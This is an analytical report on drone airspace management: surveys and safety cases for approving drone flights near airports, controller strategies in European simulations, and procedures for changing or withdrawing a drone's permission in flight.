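Before writing rules for these decisions, the SADE researchers asked people how they would decide. Gohar and colleagues described each request by four factors: the pilot, the drone, the operating conditions and the mission. Each factor had three levels, such as a novice, average or experienced pilot. The researchers chose nine of the 81 possible combinations. Each participant saw five of the nine, chosen at random, approved or rejected each one, and rated how much each factor had mattered.

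One request was to film a school soccer game near a small airport, in winds close to the drone's limit. The pilot had few flight hours, and the drone had crashed once with a different pilot because of a faulty compass, which the owner had since replaced.

The researchers recruited participants at an airport's aviation day, through an organisation for emergency drone crews, and on online forums and social media. They received 96 responses and kept 46 after removing incomplete ones and those that gave the same answer throughout. Most participants flew drones. Only nine described themselves as concerned community members and two as city planners, so the results mostly reflect the views of people who want access to the airspace.

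Participants gave the most weight to the weather and the mission, and less to the histories of the pilot and the drone. Within the pilot's history, they cared more about experience in similar conditions than about crashes or how long ago those happened. That supports judging a drone's reputation on comparable flights. Pilots with the FAA's commercial certificate put more weight on the mission than uncertified participants did, and less on pilot experience and drone history. Both groups ranked drone history last.

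Drone history ranked low, yet checking the previous flight would have been enough to justify refusing the six-rotor drone that crashed. Opinions can show which rules people will accept, but measuring how much each factor matters for safety requires data on accidents and faults. Gohar and colleagues had no such data set because drone traffic management had run only in controlled trials and LAANC does not collect detailed information about flights.

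Some requests split the participants almost evenly. In one, a novice wanted to inspect a building in good conditions with a good drone, but had once lost control of a different drone and hit a house. Eleven participants approved the flight, 13 refused it and two were unsure.

| Participants | Approved | Refused | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified pilots (16) | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Others (10) | 6 | 3 | 1 |

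Gohar and colleagues concluded that the verdicts on this request were not associated with certification. Certified pilots seem stricter in the table, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the two groups judged alike. Across all the requests, certified pilots approved fewer than the others did. The researchers suspect that certified pilots' training makes them look for hazards, or that the short descriptions left out details these pilots would want before saying yes.

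Ten of the 16 certified pilots refused and five approved, which is still a wide disagreement among people with the same training. This weakens the idea that software could simply copy expert judgement. It also strengthens the case for written criteria, since at present a novice's chance of approval would depend on who read the request.

Several participants rejected automation in their comments. "Don't use AI for this", one wrote. Another feared that software would misread an operator's intent or wording, and a third asked how it could judge the urgency of an emergency. Others were willing to let software decide as long as a person monitored it and could intervene. A few argued that small drones pose so little danger that most requests should simply go through. Few participants answered the open questions, so the comments show what concerns people had but not how common each was.

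In response to the distrust, the researchers proposed that software make the first decision and that people handle appeals and complicated cases. They also suggested adding a third answer to yes and no, a conditional authorisation that limits the flight. The questionnaire did not offer this option. It would suit the novice's building inspection well, because the manager could admit the flight with a lower ceiling and a wide margin from neighbouring houses. A second questionnaire that included the conditional answer could show whether it reduces disagreement or only leads people to disagree about the conditions instead.

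Conditional answers would also help improve the software. Gohar and colleagues expect an authorisation system to start with fixed rules and probably adopt machine learning as it accumulates data. But a refused flight produces no data on whether it would have gone well. If the system wrongly refuses novices, its data will contain few successful novice flights, and retraining on that data may not correct the mistake. Admitting borderline drones on probation would provide the missing data at a lower risk than admitting them unconditionally.

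Participants also worried that growing commercial traffic would push hobbyists out of the airspace, or that expensive equipment requirements would price them out. A recent example is the FAA's rule that most drones must broadcast an electronic identity. SADE could add to these costs because its design uses a custom chip on each drone to exchange messages with the zone. The FAA commissioned CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a year-long project that used simulated operators to study fair access to airspace more broadly.

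### A safety case for every flight

Since the questionnaire, the SADE researchers have worked on a simulator, on basing entry decisions on reputations and certifications, and on producing safety cases automatically. Engineers normally write a safety case by hand for one system, such as a new airliner, over a long period. A hobbyist who wants to take photographs this afternoon doesn't have time to do that. In *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025), Hunter, Gohar and colleagues propose a method called SafeSPLE, which fills in a common template for each flight.

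The first step is to list the hazards and link each one to the features of a flight that contribute to it. These features form a tree called a feature model, with rules about which can occur together. A flight has one purpose, such as recreation, delivery or search and rescue. The airspace is either sparse or congested, and there may or may not be people below. Those three choices alone give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The partial model in the study has 51 features and 288,202 valid combinations, too many to write a separate safety case for each.

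The second step is to write the template. Its main claim is that the drone can fly safely in the zone. The template breaks this into smaller claims, each supported by a piece of evidence. It uses named parameters, such as the forecast gust speed and the highest wind the drone can handle, instead of fixed numbers. The third step is to fill in these parameters for one flight, using weather services, manufacturers' specifications and information from the pilot. The finished case passes if every piece of evidence holds.

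The case study covers only a small part of the full model. It first checks the pilot, who passes with a certificate and enough flight hours. A pilot who lacks either can still pass with a safety case based on the weather and the battery, because Hunter and colleagues want newer pilots to be able to learn and fly when it is safe.

Hunter and colleagues filled in the second template for two widely available drones:

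| Check | DJI Mini 4 Pro, just over $1,000 | DEERC D20, about $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts against the drone's limit | 6 m/s against 10 m/s | 8 m/s against an assumed 3 m/s |
| Temperature against the drone's range | Mid-20s °C, range −10 to 40 °C | Mid-30s °C, range 0 to 40 °C |
| Visibility, with the drone in the pilot's sight | Unlimited | 3 km |
| Rain or snow | None | None |
| Planned flight against endurance | 16 of 34 minutes | 5 of about 10 minutes |
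| Result | Passes | Fails on wind |

The D20's manual warns against flying in wind but gives no maximum speed, so the researchers assumed 3 m/s. On the day in the example, the drone would have failed the check under any plausible assumption. In a 4 m/s breeze, however, the result would depend entirely on the assumed figure. A default of zero would rule out almost all outdoor flying, and a generous one could let a fragile drone fly in strong wind. The problem is bigger for home-built drones, because their owners have to supply or estimate every figure themselves. This makes their safety cases more uncertain and makes it easy to enter overly favourable figures.

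The battery check is also crude, because it compares the planned flight time with the maker's endurance figure and ignores wind and battery voltage. The survey drone's ten-leg plan would pass this check but exceed the controller's 12-minute limit, which the example template does not include. A drone therefore needs a feasibility check for the limits in its authorisation as well as a safety case for the conditions on the day.

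The case study lets qualified pilots skip the weather check, although the questionnaire's participants ranked weather above the pilot's history. Under these rules, an experienced certified pilot could enter with the $50 drone in 8 m/s gusts. Hunter and colleagues reply that the authorities already trust such pilots to make these checks themselves. The argument is reasonable for someone who steers one drone within sight. It is weaker for a remote pilot supervising many autonomous flights, because hours at the controls are little evidence of whether each aircraft's software will cope with the wind.

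### A gate or a checklist

Hunter and colleagues describe two ways for a drone traffic management system to use the finished safety case. The system can use the case as a gate that decides the request, so that a failed case means refusal. It can also send the case to the pilot as an advisory checklist and admit anyone who is certified or trusted.

A gate protects people who have no say in the pilot's decision, such as the crew of a passing helicopter and people on the ground. It is also consistent, whereas the questionnaire's participants reached different decisions from the same facts. It would have stopped the second flight of the six-rotor drone if the template included maintenance. A checklist would probably not have stopped that flight, because the pilot had already ignored that the drone was out of service.

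The argument for a checklist is that a certified pilot is responsible for the flight and often knows things that the template omits. Hunter and colleagues note that regulators seldom exclude a pilot who is legally allowed to fly unless there has been a serious problem. American rules currently generally favour checklists. An assumed wind limit is also a poor reason to refuse someone, but it is a useful warning to recheck the wind. The pilot can get a partly completed case weeks before a flight and a fuller one when a reliable forecast is available.

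The choice between gate and checklist could depend on the quality of the evidence. If gusts exceed the manufacturer's published limit, refusal is easy to justify. If the template had to assume a limit, the system could ask for more information or send a warning. Hunter and colleagues leave the choice open, and different zones could reasonably choose differently.

The distinction is less clear for an autonomous drone. If no person reads the checklist before take-off, the drone's software needs a rule for handling a failed item. Any rule that keeps the drone on the ground turns the checklist into a gate, but the operator controls that gate.

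Under either approach, the software links each element of the finished case to its place in the template, so a refused operator can learn which part failed and then wait for the wind to drop or bring a more capable drone. A LAANC manager, by contrast, can deny a request without giving a reason. The failed item could also become a condition of approval. For example, the D20 might be allowed to fly only while gusts stay below 3 m/s, provided that someone measures them at the site.

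None of this needs a language model or any other machine learning, which may reassure people who don't want AI to decide. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino and Vaiuso, 2026) does use AI, but to help applicants and authorities with safety assessments, and it restricts the AI's sources to authoritative regulatory texts. A transparent template can still contain a bad argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies such flaws, using a safety case for an automated flight authorisation system.

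### A simulated emergency in Chicago

*SADE-SIM* (Vadnala, Parzianello and colleagues, 2026) ran SADE's entry procedure in simulation with 32 drones at once. The scenario was an emergency at a museum in downtown Chicago, where the city's public safety department had set up a restricted zone. Five drones belonged to the department, ten to news organisations and 17 to recreational flyers. The simulator combined a model of each drone's flight with a photorealistic model of the city, and can add wind and poor satellite positioning.

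Each drone stopped at the edge of the zone and asked to enter. The airspace service could grant access for a limited time and attach conditions, in this case a minimum height of 350 ft (about 107 m). It could deny access if credentials were insufficient, the zone was full or safety margins were inadequate. A refused drone flew home, hovered outside or went somewhere else.

The public safety drones entered and stayed above 350 ft, while the others turned away at the boundary. This shows that drones can request permission, receive a decision with conditions and obey it without a person in the exchange. The time limit is useful because a drone's access ends unless someone renews it.

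The researchers fixed the verdicts in advance, so the simulation didn't test whether the software can tell a safe drone from an unsafe one. Public safety drones always received permission, and news and recreational drones never did. The lab's summary, CCL's *SADE-SIM at FSE 2026* (2026), describes the system as evaluating "mission-critical safety parameters", but in this scenario a drone's group alone determined the answer. Every drone was also programmed to ask first, so the results don't show what would happen if one entered the zone without asking.

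The height condition also needs a harder test. The public safety drones normally had to stay below 400 ft, which left them a band only 50 ft (about 15 m) deep. Whether real drones could stay within it would depend on their height sensors and the wind between tall buildings.

Vadnala and colleagues plan to simulate almost 100 drones and test protocols for managing airspace. The simulator could also test how well software judges individual drones if the researchers gave some drones hidden faults, gave the entry software only the drones' records, and then flew every drone, including those the software had refused. Counting the crashes among admitted drones and the safe flights among refused ones would show how often the software wrongly admits or refuses a drone.

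## Should a controller clear each drone or set limits for all of them?

SADE's software assesses each drone separately before letting it into the airspace. Once drones are flying near an airport, a controller still has to keep them away from airliners and helicopters. The controller can instruct single drones, much as controllers tell pilots to turn or wait, or can close and open blocks of airspace and leave the drones' software to find routes around the closed ones. In simulations with small groups of controllers, closing blocks appeared safer overall, and instructions to single drones worked best as a last resort.

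In *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, Janisch (2026) distinguishes separation from segregation. Separation keeps aircraft apart while they share airspace, whereas segregation divides the airspace so that crewed aircraft and drones never use the same block at the same time.

The main argument for segregation is the number of drones a controller would otherwise have to instruct. One simulation in the thesis had 184 drones flying near Valencia within 75 minutes. A controller who gave each drone a single instruction would have to issue one every 24 seconds, on top of handling 20 to 34 crewed flights. Closing a block of airspace takes one action, however many drones are nearby. That action changes the limits on every flight authorisation that crosses the block, and each drone's software must then recheck whether it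 can complete its flight.

Closing a block of airspace is less precise than clearing each drone, because a closure applies to all drones alike and they can't all respond in the same way. Janisch gives the example of a medical drone flying between hospitals in The Hague and Rotterdam, which can go around a closed block. A drone inspecting a railway has to stay close to the track, so the same closure can force it to land early.

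### Blocks that change hands

The European rules on dynamic airspace reconfiguration let air traffic control shrink or shift drone airspace, but they do not specify which controller should do it or with what tools. In *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Manned and Unmanned Operations in Shared Airspace*, Teutsch and Petersen describe the procedure that the European research project AURA developed between 2021 and 2023.

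AURA divided shared airspace into blocks with fixed outlines. At any moment, either air traffic control or drone traffic management controls each block. Crewed aircraft use the blocks under air traffic control, and geofences keep drones inside the others.

A change starts with a request. Air traffic control makes one when, for instance, an ambulance helicopter needs to cross a drone block. The drone side makes a "reverse" request when a drone needs airspace that controllers hold. In AURA's design, an urgent reverse request would list the blocks, their height limits, the start and end times, a priority and a reason. It resembles the survey operator's request for a 4D volume, except that the blocks are ready-made.

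An extra controller, the airspace manager, views the requested blocks on a radar display, changes them if necessary, and proposes the result to the tower controller, the approach controller and the drones' service supplier. The manager then sets a time for the change or makes it immediately. Air traffic control has the final say over any change, to protect crewed flights.

AURA's designers kept a person in charge because they assumed these situations would involve too many non-standard considerations for current automation to handle safely enough. They created a separate role to keep the work from falling on the tower and approach controllers, whom the change already affects. They also wanted to study how people make such decisions. Teutsch and Petersen expect automation to take over more of the process in time. The case for a human manager therefore rests on an assumption about what software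 can do, not on a comparison with an automatic one.

### The 2022 simulations

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and its German counterpart, DLR, tested the procedure in 2022 in a simulation of Rotterdam The Hague Airport. A tower controller and an approach controller handled busy crewed traffic while an airspace manager dealt with reverse requests. All the requests came from drones in difficulty, which put the manager under time pressure.

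The controllers liked seeing the requested blocks on their own radar displays and said this improved their situational awareness. They also found it useful to have a manager. But negotiation was slow. The manager sat apart from the other controllers, talked to them over an intercom, and found it hard to tell whether there was enough time to consult them. Requests close to the runway could greatly reduce efficiency, because the controllers might have to keep aircraft at the gate or in holding patterns. Controllers also wanted to know whether a drone was still using a block, so that they could take the block back sooner.

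These are opinions, and the simulation favoured the procedure by assuming that the drones' supplier would instantly agree to whatever the manager proposed. Teutsch and Petersen call this assumption unrealistic, since a drone may not be able to leave a block in time.

### A quicker process with fewer answers

ENSURE, the follow-up project, began in 2023 and removed the negotiation. *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Tactical Drone Mission Changes* (Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the manager accepts or rejects a reverse request and gives a reason for a rejection. The supplier passes the answer to the drone operators, who can change their plans and ask again. To judge a request, the manager uses a slider to see the blocks and the predicted positions of crewed aircraft at any future moment.

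An AURA manager could answer a request with a smaller block or a shorter time. An ENSURE manager can only approve or refuse it, like the facility managers who review LAANC requests, although the stated reason gives the operator some guidance. This simpler choice lets each manager handle more requests, which matters if drone traffic grows as the project expects.

After the manager accepts a request, the handover follows a fixed timetable:

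| Time before the handover | What happens | Block on the controllers' displays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The system publishes the change | Green |
| 4 minutes | Controllers and drone operators receive a warning | Yellow |
| 2 minutes | Latest time for both sides to confirm that they are complying | Yellow |
| 1 minute | The countdown turns red | Yellow |
| 0 | Drones may enter | Orange |

### Three controllers near Schiphol

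NLR tested this version in early 2025 in a simulation of the approach to Amsterdam Schiphol over the North Sea. Naval drones flew from an airfield near Den Helder to inspect wind farms and ship anchorages. The drone blocks reached 2,000 ft. Nearby, airliners arriving from the west had to descend from 7,000–10,000 ft to 3,000 ft, and sometimes to 2,000 ft.

Three former controllers who knew this airspace took part, one as airspace manager, one controlling the western approach sector, and one lining up arrivals for landing. They kept these roles for all five runs, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Two runs had missions planned in advance, two had missions that changed in flight, and one had a drone that deviated from its plan. The controllers rated their mental effort, awareness and teamwork after each run, and their trust in the automation at the end.

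The western controller reported far more mental effort than the other two in every run, and the manager usually reported the least. Teamwork scored between 4.2 and 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Awareness averaged about 4.5, but the western controller's rating fell to about 3 in the run with two drone missions. The manager's rating fell to 2.3 when it was unclear from the display whether a new request replaced an earlier one or added to it. The manager and the arrival controller rated their trust at about 4, and the western controller rated it at 2. The manager had seen each request in full and had time to study it, while the western controller learned of a change ten minutes before it took effect.

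The western controller also directed airliners around drone blocks that they could have flown over, sometimes before the blocks were active. The controller said a heavy workload left no time to think about the blocks' height limits. The researchers had hoped that practice would solve this, but the controller consistently said it would not.

If the controller responsible for the traffic above avoids the whole column of air anyway, a lower ceiling in a conditional authorisation takes more of the operator's time and frees no airspace. The participants suggested that the display show more prominently the lowest height that crewed aircraft could use.

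The margins around the blocks were also large. There is no standard distance between crewed aircraft and drone blocks, so the controllers used the one for military airspace, which is 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically. Around the survey drone's 0.36 km² site, the horizontal margin would keep low-flying aircraft out of about 31 km². A small drone could probably justify a smaller margin. The controllers also suggested putting the margin inside the block, which would give crewed aircraft more room and drones less.

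Based on the results, Teutsch and colleagues were confident that the procedure needs only minor refinements before flight tests. That seems optimistic. The controller with the hardest job trusted the system least and didn't use the airspace above the blocks. All three participants had worked on AURA or attended workshops for ENSURE, and they could compare the system only with their own experience of the real job. The run in which a drone departed from its plan was preliminary because the project had not yet finished the procedure for that case.

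NLR had planned flight tests over the North Sea with the Royal Netherlands Navy for 2025, but in September of that year Teutsch and colleagues still described a real drone flight as future work, to follow another round of simulations. The plan was to fly a real drone beyond its pilot's sight in the North Sea test area and show it on the simulator as if it were close to Schiphol's arrivals. Because the airliners would still be simulated, the flight would test the drone, the data links and the timing, but not the safety of real crewed aircraft nearby.

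### Steering drones with closed cells

NLR had an extra controller move blocks, while Janisch tested having the tower controller do it. The first of Janisch's three simulations involved nine licensed controllers from two countries, five of them active tower controllers. Because of the pandemic, they took part from home through a web browser.

Each controller worked through eight five-minute runs at a simulated Rotterdam airport. They closed airspace to drones by clicking on grid cells, which were either 1 nautical mile or 1 km wide. The scenarios featured airliners, light aircraft, a medical helicopter, or all of these together with twice the traffic. The controllers had to keep drones at least 600 m from crewed aircraft horizontally while delaying the drones as little as possible. They couldn't give orders to drones or crewed aircraft. If they did nothing, every aircraft would run into a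 conflict.

Janisch intended the cells to shield the paths of crewed aircraft, but most of the controllers used them to steer drones. They closed cells in front of a drone to make it pass behind a landing aircraft. Some boxed a drone in with closed cells so that it had to circle until the aircraft had passed.

The controllers had good reason to box drones in, because they knew a cell would reopen soon but the drones' software treated every closure as indefinite and started a detour. For a drone flying at 10 m/s, a 3 km detour takes five minutes, while waiting might take two. An ordinary 4D volume has an end time, which would have let the software compare the wait with the detour.

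When a controller closed a cell to steer one drone, the closure also diverted others and sometimes sent one of them into a new conflict. In about six hours of simulated traffic, drones came within 600 m of crewed aircraft nine times, mostly when the controller's approach was less cautious. More than half of these losses of separation involved medical helicopters, which don't follow published routes. The researchers had built the conflicts into the simulation, so the count is not an estimate of the real rate.

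Smaller cells let drones get closer to crewed aircraft on average. They also required more work with the display in some scenarios, and they didn't consistently shorten the drones' flights. Most participants didn't notice that the cell size had changed, but when asked, they preferred the larger cells.

### Two strategies at Valencia

The second simulation was part of AURA. Two licensed but inactive tower controllers took turns in the tower of a simulated Valencia airport, where they cleared crewed aircraft by voice and managed the drone blocks. They could now also tell a single drone to change route, circle or land. Each of the four 75-minute scenarios had 184 to 186 drones and 20 to 34 crewed flights. The controllers had to look away from the radar to sort flight strips, as real tower controllers do to look out of the window.

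Janisch identified two strategies. In the active strategy, the controller steers individual drones, for example by making one circle until an arriving aircraft has passed. The controllers often worked this way when there were few crewed aircraft. In the passive strategy, which the controllers called "activate and forget", the controller closes an area ahead of time and leaves the rest to the drones' software. They relied on it more when crewed traffic was heavy, and both said they felt more comfortable with it.

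The passive strategy depends on closing the area in time. One controller said it was easy to forget about the drones when crewed traffic was heavy. If the controller closed the area too late, they had to go back to steering the drones out before a helicopter landed.

The controllers never changed most of the blocks. Drones stayed below 500 ft and crewed aircraft mostly flew higher, so height kept them apart except near the runway and at helicopter landing sites. Two corridors let high-priority drones cross close to the runway. The controllers preferred to leave these open and close them when an aircraft approached. They never used the command to land a drone, even in emergencies.

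This simulation had only two participants, so it could identify strategies but not measure how safe they were. The results include no count of losses of separation.

### Ten controllers with better tools

The third simulation again used Rotterdam, with ten licensed controllers from four European countries, eight of whom had worked in towers. Each controller handled three scenarios with five crewed aircraft and 20 to 22 drones. The researchers built two to four conflicts into each scenario, added wind that slowed or sped up the drones, and made some drones divert to other landing sites.

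Controllers could now close several cells in one movement, or close every cell along an aircraft's predicted path with one click. A cell turned red if a drone and a crewed aircraft would arrive there at the same time. Controllers could still command single drones, but the crewed aircraft again followed fixed routes. All controllers had to apply a horizontal minimum of 1,000 m, and half also had to apply a vertical minimum of 500 ft.

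The red cells helped the controllers find conflicts, but the controllers couldn't always resolve them, and several losses of separation followed. Controllers who steered single drones struggled most. The number of losses can't be compared directly with the nine in the browser simulation, because a 1,000 m limit protects nearly three times the area of a 600 m one.

### Why closing areas seems safer

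Janisch concluded that the passive strategy appeared safer across the three simulations. One reason is that steering drones requires more checking. With five crewed aircraft and 20 drones, a controller may have to compare up to 100 pairs, and each conflict needs its own solution. Closing the cells along each crewed aircraft's path takes five actions, and it also protects the aircraft from drones that the controller hasn't noticed.

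Another reason is that small drones are slow. Those in the third simulation flew at about 24 knots (12 m/s) on average. A drone on an airliner's approach path would need about 80 seconds to move 1,000 m to the side, or more than two minutes against a 5 m/s headwind. An airliner flying at 140 knots covers nearly 6 km in 80 seconds. If the controller notices the conflict with less time than the drone needs, turning the drone can't prevent a loss of separation.

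However, the controllers chose their own strategies, which weakens the comparison. Steering is often the only option left when a closure has come too late or a helicopter has appeared unexpectedly, so it was probably used for the hardest conflicts. More cautious controllers may also have preferred to close areas. A better test would assign strategies at random and give every controller the same traffic.

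The passive strategy shifts the burden to the drones, which fly detours, wait or abandon their flights. Inspection drones are affected most because they can't do their work elsewhere. A cell 1 nautical mile wide covers more than nine times the area of the survey site, so closing it for a helicopter could stop the survey even if the helicopter passed a kilometre away. The controller could make up for the lost time by extending the survey drone's authorisation beyond 10:12.

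### Why controllers kept steering

Steering drones resembles what controllers already do. They are used to being the only person managing traffic in their airspace, and they solve conflicts by moving aircraft. Janisch also cites an experiment by Zou and Borst in which most of the 12 controllers and 12 drone experts preferred to steer drones rather than close areas.

Predictability matters as well, because after a closure a drone could choose a route the controller hadn't expected. In Valencia, the software also took a few seconds to calculate each new route, and controllers who already knew what they wanted the drone to do found it quicker to instruct it directly. They said afterwards their tools should be limited to the bare minimum so they would be less tempted to interfere.

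The design of the experiments probably caused some of the steering. In the two Rotterdam simulations, the controllers had no crewed aircraft to direct, so they could give the drones their full attention. They also had instructions to disrupt the drones as little as possible, which encourages a controller to look for a separate solution for each one. In NLR's Schiphol simulation, the western controller, who had a stream of airliners to handle, avoided whole blocks. Real towers are probably closer to the Schiphol simulation at busy times and the Rotterdam ones at quiet times.

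### Fixed boundaries, predictable drones and a separate manager

Janisch proposes stricter fixed segregation along the standard routes of crewed aircraft. Drones would stay out of these areas whether or not an aircraft was coming, so nobody would have to remember to close them. The Valencia results support this, since the height limit prevented most conflicts without action from the controllers. NLR's participants similarly suggested considering the effect on crewed traffic when designing the blocks, so that drones could use harmless ones without a decision by the manager.

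A fixed boundary wastes airspace when no aircraft is coming, but near a busy runway the loss may be small. Rotterdam has almost 200 aircraft movements a day in June. Even if they were equally spaced over 24 hours, they would be about seven minutes apart, less than the ten minutes' notice in ENSURE's timetable, so there would rarely be time to hand a block over to drones and take it back. The gaps are longer at quieter times, and both Valencia controllers suggested opening airspace near the airport to drones during off-peak hours on a fixed schedule.

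Fixed boundaries don't prevent conflicts with medical helicopters, which made up a tenth of Rotterdam's movements in 2023 and can leave in any direction. Janisch hopes to reduce these conflicts by making drones more predictable, with flight rules for drones near crewed aircraft and displays that show how the software will respond. In all three simulations, the drones' software took no action on its own to avoid crewed aircraft, partly because no rules exist for how it should. A simple rule might be that a drone waits outside a closed block if the block will reopen within three minutes, and otherwise goes around it on the side away from the runway. The controller could then predict what the drones would do before closing the block.

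This looks like the best supported of the three proposals, because controllers in both the browser simulation and Valencia overrode or worked around the software when it didn't do what they expected. But none of the simulations tested drones that followed such rules. The rules might reduce steering, or they might make it easier and so encourage it. A drone that couldn't follow the rules because of low battery or strong wind would also have to alert the controller early.

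Finally, the thesis proposes separating the roles of airspace manager and tower controller. In NLR's simulations, controllers valued the manager, who usually had the lowest workload of the three in the Schiphol runs. A manager without aircraft to clear is less likely to forget the drones when traffic is heavy. But the Schiphol runs shifted the difficulty to the western controller, who knew less than the manager and was surprised by the changes. The separate role would also need an experienced controller, whom a small airport may not be able to spare.

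Two controllers were enough to show that a busy controller may forget the drones, but too few to show how often this happens. The third Delft simulation had 30 runs, and even 30 runs without a problem would be weak evidence that a strategy is safe. The runs were also not independent, because each controller did three of them. The simulators left out the view from the tower window, and two of the three left out radio calls to pilots, which take up much of a tower controller's attention.

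The evidence for a separate manager is weaker still. NLR tested one at Rotterdam and Schiphol, and the Valencia team tested a tower controller doing both jobs, but the airports, traffic and tools all differed. Comparing the two arrangements would require one airport, the same traffic and enough controllers to try each arrangement several times. Researchers would also need to measure everyone's workload, since a separate manager may only shift work from one person to another.

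## What happens when conditions change or are broken in flight?

Drones already in the air have to respond whether a controller steers them one at a time or closes whole blocks. Suppose the survey drone takes off at 10:00 with permission until 10:12, a 60 m ceiling and a plan to photograph seven legs from 55 m. It may stray outside these limits, or the controller may need to change them before it lands. The important measure in either case is how many seconds the drone takes to get back within its limits or land.

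### Noticing that a drone has strayed

Conformance monitoring compares an aircraft's actual position and timing with its authorisation. Small deviations are normal, so alerts need a tolerance. In U-space, the service supplier sets it. Even with a tight tolerance, a drone travels some distance before anyone reacts.

If the supplier receives the drone's position once a second and sends an alert after three reports in a row from outside the block, a drone flying straight out at 10 m/s can be 30 m past the edge by then. If the alert takes 2 seconds to reach the remote pilot, who needs 5 seconds to react, the drone can be 100 m out before the pilot acts. Alerting on the first report would save only 20 m, and a single bad position reading could trigger an alert. Moving the alert line 100 m inside each edge would leave only the middle third of a block 300 m wide, so alerting the pilot can't protect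 a block this small by itself.

*Identifying Common Use Cases across Extensible Traffic Management (xTM)*, a study for NASA by Lee, Chartrand and colleagues, sets out what each party should do after a breach. It covers small drones, air taxis and aircraft flying above 60,000 ft, and groups their interactions with controllers by the event that triggers them. Some events are planned, such as the transfer of a block of airspace. The unplanned ones are equipment failure, wind or other outside conditions, a lost radio link, and weather or a new restriction that displaces many aircraft at once.

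For a small drone heading into controllers' airspace, the expected steps are:

| Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|
| Service supplier | Alerts the remote pilot and sends the drone's position, or its last known position, to the FAA's air traffic systems |
| Remote pilot | Avoids other aircraft with whatever equipment is available, telephones the controller and explains what the drone will do next |
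| Controller, if the drone is identifiable on the display | Warns other aircraft to stay clear of it |
| Controller, if only the general location is known | Clears enough airspace around that location and broadcasts a general warning |
| Remote pilot or supplier | Tells the controller when the drone has returned or landed |

These steps are written down. Lee and colleagues thought common procedures would be easier to find for planned events than for emergencies. The steps also assume that small drones normally fly well away from crewed aircraft, which leaves time for a telephone call. The survey drone starts inside an airport's controlled airspace, so there is less time for one.

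### Four changes, in seconds

When a controller changes the limits, the message has to arrive, the drone's side has to repeat the feasibility check, and the drone has to fly clear. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, lists what designers should allow for if a pilot has to respond to a boundary alert: sending and processing the data, presenting the alert, the person's reaction, and delays or gaps in the radio link. The examples below assume that software responds instead of a pilot, a message takes 5 seconds to arrive, and the new check takes 10 seconds. In those 15 seconds the drone flies another 150 m.

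At 10:05 the controller asks for the block back at 10:08 instead of 10:12. The drone is halfway along its fourth leg. It can finish that leg and the fifth, fly home and land at 10:07:40, having covered 137.5 m of the planned 192.5 m. If the controller had asked for 10:06, the drone would have had to refuse, because it needs 15 seconds for the message and the check and 60 to return, so it can't land before 10:06:15. The useful reply is "unable", followed by that time.

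If the controller lowers the ceiling to 40 m, the drone descends to 35 m to keep its 5 m buffer. At 2 m/s this takes 10 seconds, so the drone complies 25 seconds after the controller's decision. The camera photographs narrower strips from the lower height, so the last three legs cover 52.5 m of ground instead of 82.5 m. The software also has to check for obstacles on the way down.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case, in which high winds force an airport to use a different runway and controllers need the northern half of a drone area by a stated time. The supplier tells every operator about the change, and the operators file new plans. Only after all the new plans avoid the northern half does the supplier report that it will be clear. Controllers start using the runway at the agreed time.

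With less notice, the drone's first reaction matters. Suppose the survey drone is 100 m north of the new line and flying north when the controller decides. If it keeps flying during the check, it ends up 250 m north, then takes 10 seconds to turn and 25 to fly back, so it crosses the line after 50 seconds. If it stops as soon as the message arrives, it can fly back from 150 m and cross the line after about 30 seconds. Similarly, the drone that Nelson and colleagues designed stops and hovers if it breaks a safety limit during a manoeuvre, and can then return to a stored safe position. However, hovering is a poor default if a helicopter is already close.

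**Withdrawal.** If the controller wants the drone down at once, it can return to its launch point within 75 seconds. It could instead land directly below in about 43 seconds if the ground there is clear.

A helicopter flying at 120 knots covers about 4.6 km in 75 seconds. If it is closer than that when the controller withdraws the permission, it will reach the site before the drone has landed, so the controller has to delay or reroute it. A one-minute telephone call would nearly double the time needed. The ten minutes' notice in the NLR procedure is ample for the survey drone, but an ambulance helicopter's crew often can't give that much.

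### Why withdrawal is unlike refusal

Unlike a drone refused permission before takeoff, one that loses its permission in flight is already in the airspace and must fly through more of it to leave. It cannot obey an instruction to leave instantly, and software that treated that instruction as a hard rule would break it whatever it did. A usable withdrawal is therefore a final conditional authorisation that gives the drone a way out and a time by which to finish leaving.

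A drone's exit route may cross airspace that has also closed. If the controller takes back the part of the site that contains the launch point, the drone needs either a corridor to it or another landing place. The operator can name a second landing place in the original request, so nobody has to find one in the 15 seconds after a withdrawal.

Some aircraft can't leave the airspace on request. High-altitude balloons can slow their descent but can't easily stop it, so controllers have to move other traffic out of the way. Controllers should know before they let such a balloon start descending that they can't take the permission back.

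*Identification and Development of Coordination Procedures*, by Lee, Bakowski and colleagues, examines how to close an area above or near 60,000 ft while aircraft are still flying in it. Inside the area, operators monitor their own conformance and agree among themselves how to stay apart. If the airspace below 60,000 ft reverts to controllers when the area closes, they can take over responsibility for the remaining aircraft. Above that height there is usually no such service, and aircraft need reservations, which planners arrange 24 to 72 hours ahead. The paper concludes that a closure there may need the same notice so that every aircraft has somewhere to go.

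When a closure displaces many aircraft at once, they can end up queuing for new clearances. In one of NASA's air taxi scenarios, a new flight restriction blocks a corridor, and the suppliers ask to borrow a pre-agreed neighbouring block of airspace for two hours, starting in ten minutes. In another, a thunderstorm blocks the corridor, and each air taxi hovers at a separate point and asks a controller for a clearance, which the controller issues as workload permits. If each clearance took one minute, the tenth air taxi would hover for nine minutes, and hovering uses a lot of battery power. Borrowing a block seems better wherever planners can define it beforehand.

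### When the radio link fails

A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive a change or answer "unable". Operators therefore store an action in the drone before take-off, usually to return to a set place and land. The supplier shares this plan with air traffic control so that controllers can predict the flight. Lee and colleagues expect an aircraft without a stored plan to continue on its current heading. The survey drone would then leave its half-square within a minute.

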